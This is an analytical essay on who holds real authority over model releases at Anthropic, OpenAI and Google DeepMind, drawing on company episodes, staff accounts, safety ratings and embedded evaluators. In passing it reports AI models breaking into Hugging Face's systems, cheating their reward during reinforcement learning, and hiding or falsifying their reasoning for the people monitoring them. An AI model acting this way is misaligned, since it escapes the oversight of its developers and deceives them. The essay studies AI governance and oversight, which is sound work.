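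Under the old RSP, the same finding would probably have started an argument about whether to pause. GovAI observed that the new threshold matches Anthropic's old definition of its highest level of automated research, and the company had promised to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now recommends that developers at this threshold protect against theft by the most capable states, but it will not commit to that standard unilaterally. In November 2026, an RSO who thought the company's security fell short could cite this recommendation but no longer had a promise to cite.

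Critics judged the same events more harshly. Techkoll reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that AI able to build itself was their competitive advantage. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. If so, reaching the threshold is commercial progress as well as a danger, and a safety officer who wanted to slow down at that point would have been opposing the company's main plan.

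### The six-week delay

On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay was meant to improve the protection of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was unhappy with its progress. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

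News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Lotz described a delay to pretraining. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause would cost more in the short run because it keeps finished models from paying customers, while a pretraining delay holds up a model that does not exist yet.

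Apart from the two commitments that depend on competitors, Anthropic's written rules did not settle the choice, so the decision is best described as management's, with Amodei as its public face. Kaplan may have pressed for it or only agreed to it. The decision surprised at least one careful reader of the company's plans, Mowshowitz, who a month earlier had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

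Along with the delay, Amodei announced that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. He wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait would help safety staff because they would get the time without having to ask for it, and an executive who wanted to go faster would have to break a public promise. But Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, and the announcement, as reported, gave no safety officer the right to extend them.

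It is hard to measure how much the delay set Anthropic back, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would have given up about half its lead. Amodei also wrote that the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times before. Yet Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that a careful company was worth more, or that a company able to wait must have a strong position.

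The safety officer and the chief executive could easily agree on this delay, which raised the share price. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the RSO asked for a six-month delay while the price was falling.

### OpenAI: a rushed launch and a halt

The best-known complaint about rushed testing at OpenAI concerns GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, then a few months old, called for testing but set no minimum period.

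OpenAI's leadership set the launch date, and some staff felt pressured to finish in time. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests found no risk high enough to block a release under the framework, so the company did not overrule a negative result. However, testers with so little time could have missed such a risk. The launch went ahead on schedule, with no commercial cost.

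In August 2026, OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It also introduced the 30-minute alarm that stops a test if staff cannot clear it. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and linked the delay to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Press accounts describe a complete halt in work on Astra, which is more than OpenAI confirmed. It is unclear whether the two-week pause was part of the same delay.

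Of these episodes, Astra's outcome fits a written rule best, because the Preparedness Framework requires a halt at the Critical level. An executive who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break that rule, whereas Amodei could have started training on time in November without breaking any explicit rule.

But a condition on the company is different from a right held by a safety officer. The Safety Advisory Group only advises the leadership, and OpenAI did not publish its advice on Astra. The model came out in early September, so the delay probably lasted only weeks. The delay's cost in sales is not public.

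### Google DeepMind: late documents and a limited release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, on 16 April. For about three weeks, outsiders could use the model without being able to see the results of its safety tests.

Google said it had not yet published the card because the March release was experimental. It said it had tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The Frontier Safety Framework did not set a publication date, but in 2023 Google had promised the American government it would publish reports on significant new models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a similar international pledge.

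The card's lateness shows that Google could release the model before publishing the card. It doesn't show that anyone at Google ignored a warning, because staff may have finished every test before March and taken three weeks to write up the results. The public record doesn't show who chose to release the model first or what the safety staff advised. Google avoided a three-week delay in a fast-moving market, but its reputation suffered somewhat.

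In October 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available only to selected users. It may have done so because safety staff found a danger, but companies also limit releases when they are short of computing power or want to try a product with a few customers first. Google's framework lets the company skip the full risk assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so a limited release may also mean that safety staff have not finished assessing the model.

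### Who settled each case

The table puts the nine episodes in order of date. "Company" means that the announcement did not identify a person or committee.

| Episode | Risk | What the rules required | Who decided | Known advice from safety staff | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Possible catastrophic misuse | Tests, with no minimum time | OpenAI's leadership | Some complained of pressure | Launch on time; no delay cost |
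| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None announced | Reports on major models, with no fixed date | Company | Not public | Model card three weeks late; criticism |
| RSP rewrite, February 2026 | Automated AI research | Board approval | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO (inferred) | Those behind the rewrite supported it | Promise to pause dropped; no cost |
| Mythos limits, until June 2026 | Cyberattacks | No cyber threshold | Company | Not public | Limited access; lost sales |
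| Anthropic pause, summer 2026 | Unauthorized actions by a model | No pause | Company | Not public | Several weeks without some training |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | A halt until OpenAI specified safeguards | Company | Not public | Delay, probably of weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Company | Not public | Access for selected users only |
| Research threshold, November 2026 | Automated AI research | Research, monitoring and reports | Company | Most leaned against a crossing in July | No delay |
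| Next Claude model, November 2026 | Theft and poor alignment | No delay | Chief executive announced it | Not public | At least six weeks; shares up about 7% |

A safety officer's formal right did not decide the outcome of any episode in the table. That would require the officer to refuse to approve something the chief executive wanted to do, and the refusal to prevail because of a rule. In most of the episodes, there is no evidence that the two sides disagreed.

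The RSP rewrite comes closest to a case in which the RSO's consent was formally necessary. If the current procedure applied, Kaplan could have kept the promise to pause in the policy by refusing to propose its removal. So the clearest likely use of an RSO's formal right in the record is to help remove a restriction on the company. Kaplan may have sincerely thought the promise harmful, so this was not necessarily a failure, but giving an RSO the right to decide does not guarantee that they will use it to restrict the company.

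Astra is the best evidence that rules can matter even when safety staff have no veto. Without the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, OpenAI might have found it easier to finish Astra first and improve the safeguards later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule changed the decision, because the leadership might have slowed down anyway after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. These might be stronger cases, but they are not in the table because the models and the reasons are unknown. They would also be examples of board members using their authority, since the committee consists of directors, not employees who test models.

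When a company held back, the choice of its chief executive or its leadership as a whole explains the outcome at least as well as any right held by a safety officer. This applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. In the known cases, Anthropic has paused or delayed more often, but mostly when its own policy allowed it to continue. One would expect this of a company whose leaders care about safety and prefer to keep the decision for themselves.

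### Why refusals rarely become public

The companies produced most of this record, and they had reasons to publish what they chose to publish. An announced pause can impress customers, recruits and regulators. At Anthropic, it also fits Amodei's theory that good examples put pressure on rivals. After OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in August and September 2026, Nolan observed that they appeared to be competing over which was more attentive to safety.

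A company has little reason to disclose an internal refusal. Suppose an RSO tells the chief executive that a model is not ready, and he agrees to wait a month. The company has no launch to announce, and customers never knew the original date. Disclosing the refusal later would reveal that the chief executive had wanted to release a model his own safety officer considered unsafe. Lawyers would advise against disclosing it, especially before a share sale.

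Refusals can also happen well before a public release. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on reviews before internal use. If such a review keeps a model from the company's own engineers, outsiders may never learn it existed.

If refusals rarely become public, the absence of reported ones is only weak evidence that a company's safety officer never blocks a launch. Suppose an officer blocks ten launches a year and each refusal has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At a company whose officer never blocks a launch, the chance of seeing no refusals is 100%. Seeing none therefore raises the odds that a company is the second kind rather than the first by a factor of only about 1.7. The 5% is a guess. If each refusal had a 50% chance of becoming public, at least one of the ten would almost certainly do so, and the absence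 of reports would be strong evidence.

OpenAI's case partly tests that guess. The public might never have learned that the company's Safety and Security Committee twice asked for a delay if the committee's chair had not testified in a lawsuit. No one has questioned Kaplan under oath in the same way, so it would be unfair to count the lack of known refusals against Anthropic when comparing it with OpenAI.

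The record has a second bias, in the opposite direction. Companies don't want to announce that they overruled their safety staff either, but the staff may talk, as employees did in the GPT-4o case. Unhappy staff are more likely to call a journalist than those whose advice the company followed. As a result, most stories about restraint come from companies, and most about haste come from former or anonymous employees. These stories leave out the ordinary case in which a tester asks for another week and gets it.

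Outside reviewers can fill some of the gap, but only with the company's permission. METR saw non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, but Anthropic had the right to redact any of that data from METR's published review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether that material mattered to METR's conclusions. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the same kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November announcement.

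A company could correct much of this bias without revealing secrets by publishing, once a year, how many times the people with a right to approve models had refused or asked for a delay, and how many of those refusals had stood. Anthropic already gives its board a quarterly account of reported breaches of the RSP. A similar count of refusals, with no model names or technical details, would be more informative about the RSO's real authority than any of the nine episodes.

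## What current and former staff say

Staff accounts can fill some of the gaps in company announcements. The most useful account would come from someone who assessed a model, asked for more time and can say who refused. The best-known statements are mostly about the danger of AI in general. These don't show how much authority safety staff have, because an employee can fear AI even at a company that always follows its safety staff's advice.

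### OpenAI: complaints about computing power and time

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and would do it.

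Leike's statement is direct evidence about authority over resources. He was a senior leader, and OpenAI had publicly promised his team computing power, but he still could not get what he thought the team needed. He did not claim to have tried to stop a launch. He joined Anthropic later that month, which fits his complaint but also gave him a stake in a rival.

That summer, staff complained that a week was too little time to test GPT-4o. Theirs is the most specific of these accounts because it concerns a particular model and deadline.

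Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his resignation statement, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he compared the two companies and wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This is a judgement about OpenAI's culture, and Coxon may have seen little of how its safety reviews ended because he worked on pretraining.

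The July 2026 departure of OpenAI's head of safety systems is harder to interpret. Stan linked it to the merger of safety with research, and a manager can leave after a reorganization without having lost an argument about a model.

### Anthropic: pressure, but no described refusal

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, NDTV reported. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people in organizations "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in MIT Sloan ME's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.

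The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this to mean that the company had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma's wording supports that reading only weakly. He had seen the same difficulty in himself, according to Gizmodo, and was proud of his work on safeguards. He also wrote about a series of world crises well beyond AI. As head of a safety team, he was well placed to know whether managers overruled its advice, but the passages the press quoted don't mention a model, a decision or a person who overruled him. He left about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which may be a coincidence.

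Coxon was much harsher, accusing both his employers of "gambling with our lives". But he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later, or "skip steps in the oversight process". His testimony is slight evidence that nobody at Anthropic overruled safety staff, though he had been there for only four months.

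Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, most recently leading a team that built internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. He cited the abandoned promise to pause as a safety policy that had given way to competition.

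That bar matters for real authority because a safety officer who wants a delay has to clear it, whatever the policy allows. But Zarkesh didn't describe a case in which safety staff asked for a delay and were refused. He also gave Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving researchers to safety.

Some serving staff defended the company while agreeing with much of the criticism. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead, confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies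 keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In the quoted remarks, neither man addressed whether he could hold back a model.

### Google DeepMind: departures with few details

Mills reported that AI researchers, "particularly from Google", had resigned over safety after years of work, but did not name them or describe a decision they had opposed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. A year later, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to give up its military contracts. The letter was about military customers and does not show whether a safety researcher can delay a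 Gemini model.

These cases are too few and too vague to support a comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI. Their small number also doesn't show that Google DeepMind's safety staff are content, since the company has said its confidentiality terms restrict public disclosure.

### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

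Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also pointed to a delay in pretraining.

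The report is good evidence that staff at both companies expect executives to make the final decision, since people who could block a release themselves would have less reason to worry about what executives might choose. But the fear is about future decisions. At the time, the companies were still holding the models back, and Mills did not report any case of a manager overruling a safety objection.

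The proposal to keep models internal could also reduce safety staff's formal authority, because Anthropic's policy has no separate approval procedure for internal use between Risk Reports. Anthropic's reply is right on the substance, but it doesn't identify who could block internal use.

Marks described the leadership differently, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon likewise said that executives and senior researchers voiced more fear in private than in the press. Marks, Coxon and the Axios sources could all be right, because an executive can be very worried about AI and still underestimate a specific problem that a tester found.

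### How a culture could do the work of a veto

If executives share the safety staff's worries, risky proposals are dropped before anyone has to block them. Engineers outside the safety teams report problems because they care about them. Anyone can disagree openly, so leaders hear bad news. And if leaders ignored the warnings, they would still need their staff to carry out a launch.

Suppose that releasing Heron, the hypothetical model with an unfinished biology test, takes 40 engineers, and 15 of them refuse to work on it until the test is done. The chief executive cannot replace them in a week, so they delay the launch even though they have no formal right to do so. In some ways this is stronger than a sign-off right. The chief executive could try to get around a sign-off right by reassigning the safety officer who holds it or arguing about what a policy means, but neither would get the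 engineers back to work.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back as chief executive by threatening to leave. Employees who feared a launch could in principle use the same threat against a chief executive.

This argument is most plausible for Anthropic. The company had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

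*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes Anthropic from the inside in late 2022 and early 2023, when it had about 40 people. Vendrov found the leadership "very responsive to criticism". A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had done. When the company surprised staff with a sushi chef, a co-founder who would have preferred rice and beans objected that they weren't there to get rich.

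Open dissent seems to have survived Anthropic's growth. Coxon's resignation prompted many internal messages, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and eleven weeks later Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead.

Dario Amodei also defends Anthropic's record by pointing to choices that no safety officer could have forced on him. In October 2026 he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list that included strict filters on biology, the delay of Mythos and support for California's SB 53 law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot by making these choices, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. He called its safety culture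 "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

### How that culture can fail

A culture that depends on whom a company hires is hard to maintain when hiring is very fast. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei was worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons, and that candidates were being asked a blunt question about money in interviews.

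The stock market listing adds to the problem. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but little more than a week later its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Employees who own shares can now see how much bad news costs them. If the 15 engineers refused to launch Heron, they would be risking their colleagues' savings as well as their own jobs.

Much also depends on Amodei. He leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article. A successor with other priorities would have the same audience. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre of its AI.

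A more serious objection is that Anthropic's culture may favour speed even when everyone sincerely believes in it. Coxon wrote that people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel they have to get there first. Zarkesh, drawing on longer experience, made the same point that if Anthropic is the most careful company, keeping it ahead looks like the altruistic choice, and a compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

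In his memoir, Vendrov writes that he felt Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered, but his colleagues were so persuasive that he never won an argument, and he concluded that he needed better arguments. Someone in his position can speak freely at a company with an open culture and still change nothing. On these accounts, staff at Anthropic can disagree more easily than they can secure a delay. A sign-off right would especially help someone like Vendrov, because its holder can insist on waiting without first winning the argument.

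### Why staff accounts are hard to weigh

People who think a company is reckless tend to leave it, and people who think well of it tend to stay, so neither group is typical. Zarkesh noted that few people leave Anthropic, and admitted that he hadn't fully noticed his own motivated reasoning until he left. The Axios sources are also a small group. Even if 25 of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about half a percent of its staff.

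Confidentiality agreements keep the most important details out of staff accounts. Vendrov chose to describe emotional moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of the agreements he had signed. An account of a disputed launch would probably reveal test results or plans, which such agreements cover. Staff may also clear their words with the company, even when they don't need permission to criticize it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about his move to the company, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith spoke only for himself but disclosed that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

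Financial stakes can bias a witness in either direction. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes his warning more credible, but he still owns part of OpenAI. Current staff have a reason to avoid alarming investors, but they may also gain from dramatic warnings, which can make a product sound powerful. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) acknowledges that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing when the companies talk about extinction. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

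Press attention doesn't depend on how much a witness knows about safety decisions. Coxon had never worked on a safety team, but his post drew 159 million views, by Newton's count. The attention also led to a dispute over what he meant. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Coxon had not been talking mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), an essay by a critic of the company.

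## How outside organizations assess the three labs

Company announcements and staff accounts mostly cover one company at a time, while outside assessors can ask the same questions about all three. The main ratings rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. But few of their questions concern who can stop a release, and the order is different on the published accountability scores alone.

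### Anthropic leads the general ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The individual grades are confidential.

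SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates the companies' published safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adapts criteria from other high-risk industries and groups them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Decision rights belong under governance, one of the four categories, so a company could earn many of its points by describing its tests and safeguards well, even if its safety staff had little power to act on the results.

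| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall score out of 4.3 (July 2026) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| AI Safety Index, governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| SaferAI rating (2025) | 35% | 33% | 20% |

SaferAI rated none of the companies above "weak" in 2025. It had updated its ratings by July 2026, so the percentages describe older frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's results are not fully independent of SaferAI's. For the safety frameworks area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading.

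Three of the four indicators in the index's governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The index covers the right to approve or block a model under safety frameworks instead, as part of an indicator called risk governance. The panel graded whole areas, not individual indicators, so its grades can't be used to rank the companies on sign-off rights alone. Averaging the governance and safety frameworks grades, with a B worth 3.0 and a C worth 2.0, gives Anthropic 2.85, OpenAI 2.15 and Google DeepMind 1.85, which leaves the order unchanged.

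The written comments are more informative about decision rights. The institute recommended that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". It asked Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and undergo an independent audit. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. The panel credited Anthropic with having a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The institute's main recommendations to Anthropic included restoring the company's promise to pause, but did not include strengthening the officer's position.

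The panel also considered how companies had treated people who spoke up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination as the reason. An engineer at Google DeepMind claimed the company had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work. Google disputes this claim. The institute knew of no recent case at Anthropic. Neither dispute was about a safety test or the release of a dangerous model, so they are better evidence of how companies tolerate dissent than of who has authority over launches.

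All these grades are already somewhat old. The institute assessed version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and gathered its evidence before OpenAI decided in July to put its safety teams under a research executive.

### Google comes first on accountability for complaints

The institute rated each company's whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously and how soon they get an answer. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

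Four of the items concern who handles a complaint and whether that person is independent of the people it accuses. These are the closest the published scores come to decision rights and accountability:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for complaints about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 |
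| Independent investigators with enough expertise and resources | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of these four | 3.75 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| Published score for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Google scores highest on these items by a large margin, followed by OpenAI and then Anthropic. The order of the last two depends on one disputable item, complaints about executives. Anthropic's zero seems too low, because under version 3.4 of the RSP, complaints about the RSO go to at least one director. Full marks would raise Anthropic's average to 6.25. OpenAI's 10 seems too high, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative found no direct route in its policy to the board committee that oversees safety. A zero would lower OpenAI's average to 2, and Google would still rank first with either change.

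Google might also lead on the policy as a whole. The institute gave it 9 for the group of items specific to AI safety, although it scored each of the four items in that group 10. The overall score is the average of five such groups, so correcting the 9 to a 10 would raise Google to 5.8, just above Anthropic.

This doesn't show that a safety researcher at Google DeepMind can delay a Gemini model. The four items concern complaints, which can get a fair hearing months after the model launches. Google's scores also depend heavily on its answers to the questionnaire, which describe internal policies that outsiders can't check.

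### Scores reward companies that publish more

The institute gave a company zero on any item for which it found no information, so a zero could mean that the company does nothing or that it hasn't described what it does. All three companies got zero on every item about checking and running the reporting system, including secure records, staff training and outside certification. Given its size, Google probably keeps secure records of complaints despite its score.

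If Google had declined to answer the questionnaire, many of its scores would have fallen to zero and it would have dropped far behind the other two labs, even though its employees would have had the same rights.

Scores for safety frameworks have a similar problem. OpenAI openly lets its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, whereas Google doesn't identify the members of its Launch Review forum. If Google's head of safety has a veto in that forum, assessors can't see it and so can't give the company credit for it. If Google published a list of members with no safety staff on it, its framework would deserve a higher mark for clarity, even though the list would confirm that safety staff had no vote.

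Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google did some good safety research but received a low rating in 2025 because its policies contained few solid commitments. A rating of commitments should penalize that, and it is misleading only if readers treat it as a measure of how much influence Google's researchers have.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell apart "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Its index could therefore be unfair to Anthropic, whose staff say that people there take the dangers seriously and argue openly.

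Still, publishing rules can give safety staff some power. An employee can quote a published rule to an executive who wants to ignore it, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Publication also exposes a company to criticism. The panel could object to OpenAI's override only because OpenAI had disclosed it. Anthropic therefore deserves part of its lead, but that lead is in written, checkable commitments, some of which give safety staff no right to decide anything.

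### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, members of outside organizations who work inside an AI company. These evaluators might find out whether the chief executive listens to the safety officer, which outsiders can't learn from reading a safety framework.

In two outside assessments, the companies could restrict what the reviewers published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, then approved which of that information METR could disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but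 it made no redactions and its feedback led only to minor changes.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

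OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said that they would publish independently, but that it could redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Two of the projects are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI limits what the team can access, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly.
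- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on site, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of that pledge. He hoped OpenAI would use the pilots to move toward fuller access.

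It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has an equivalent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, noted that chief executives of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting such assessments, but this does not show that Google DeepMind has hosted one. Google uses outside testers before some releases, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that it pays them, as OpenAI does. Testers with access only to the model learn what it can do but little about who decides to release it.

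Inside access could also let evaluators raise concerns earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. An embedded evaluator could speak up before that internal use began, when it would be easier for OpenAI to wait.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do for safety staff

None of these announcements gives an evaluator the right to stop a model. Evaluators have at most an advisory role, in the sense used for safety staff, with the advantage that they can publish some of their advice.

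Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but Gyges' complaint was mainly about social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff were close to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

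Gyges is right that embedded evaluators have no formal authority. Dario Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor acts for a public authority that can order the bank to change course. METR's access comes from Anthropic, which wants to keep building models. METR can still have influence, though. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced terms under which it gave up its veto over METR's conclusions. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would also embarrass Anthropic, which had just advertised it.

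METR could be an especially useful source on the RSO. In his September pledge, as Gyges quotes it, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That could include checking whether the RSO sees test results in time and whether launches wait for the officer's approval. If the RSO refused to approve the hypothetical model Heron and the chief executive launched it anyway, METR's team might see this and report it, unless Anthropic redacted the disagreement as sensitive information.

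Apollo's and Transluce's projects are less likely to produce such evidence because they study models and tests. For example, Transluce might find that one of OpenAI's alignment tests misses deceptive behaviour. That would matter a great deal if OpenAI relied on the test to block a model from internal use, but it wouldn't show who could waive the result.

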